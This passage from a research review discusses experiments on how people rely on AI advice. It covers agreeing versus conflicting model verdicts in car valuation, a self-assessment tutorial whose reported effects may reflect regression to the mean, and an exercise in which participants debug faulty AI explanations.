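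The separate verdicts changed behaviour only when they agreed with each other, as the next table shows.

| | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed, hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Verdicts agreed, shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts conflicted, hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Verdicts conflicted, shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People thus took agreement among the verdicts as confirmation, but conflict did not make them more cautious. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed, so agreement did not indicate accuracy. The same language model also produced all the verdicts, so they could share mistakes.

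In a real system, agreement might indicate accuracy, in which case people would be right to follow the advice more readily. The participants received no feedback, so they could not learn whether it did. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining what the conflict means for the system's reliability. They have not tested this, and it would help only if conflicts predicted errors.

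Participants had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds before moving on, but even this did not lead them to use the conflicts. The study excluded car dealers and professional appraisers, who might have known whether to give the photographs or the technical details more weight.

### Training people before they use the system

A tutorial can teach people about their own mistakes as well as the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested one with 249 people recruited online. Participants answered two sets of six logic questions with AI advice, and the AI was right on four questions in each set. Between the sets, everyone answered four more questions. The tutorial groups were shown the right answers to these four and told why any wrong choice they had made was wrong, while the other participants got no feedback.

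After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. Among those who took the tutorial, 50 overrated themselves and 37 underrated themselves. The table compares their results on the first six questions with those on the last six.

| | Overrated themselves: before | After | Underrated themselves: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
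| Switched to right advice when first answer was wrong | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Kept right first answer when advice was wrong | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who had overrated themselves and could harm people who had underrated themselves. They suggest that people in the second group began to feel superior to the AI after learning how good they were. The declines in the second group met the researchers' corrected threshold for significance, but the improvements in the first group did not.

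But chance could produce the same pattern. Someone lucky on the first six questions will often do better than she expects, so the researchers will class her as underrating herself. Her score will probably fall on the next six, because her luck is unlikely to last. Someone unlucky at first will tend to improve for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, would also make people's estimates of their own scores look better after the tutorial, because the comparison left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right.

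These before-and-after figures include only people who took the tutorial. The same comparison among people who got no feedback would show how much of the change was due to chance. Across all participants, results on the last six questions did not differ significantly between people who had taken the tutorial and those who had not. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped one group and harmed the other, so the effects cancelled out, but the result is equally consistent with a tutorial that had little effect on anyone.

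He and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a short session taught people something more specific, that a model may perform worse on some kinds of data than on others. People then relied on the model less for cases unlike those it had learned from. This lesson resembles a warning about fingernails more than a lesson about one's own ability.

Practice at finding the AI's errors could in principle teach people when to distrust it. *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022), a master's thesis also from Delft, had 234 online workers judge whether reviews were fake with the help of an AI that highlighted influential words. As training, they corrected faulty highlights and received feedback. Bharos expected them to learn that neither the AI's advice nor its explanations were always reliable, and to judge later advice more critically.

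The debugging exercise did not make participants' reliance on the AI more appropriate. They relied on it less afterwards, and Bharos suggests that seeing its weaknesses early may have discouraged them. Correcting the highlights took extra work, and people who still could not tell which advice was wrong had little to gain from trusting the AI less. A debugging exercise for physicians might work better if the errors followed a pattern they could recognise in later patients, but Bharos did not test professionals.
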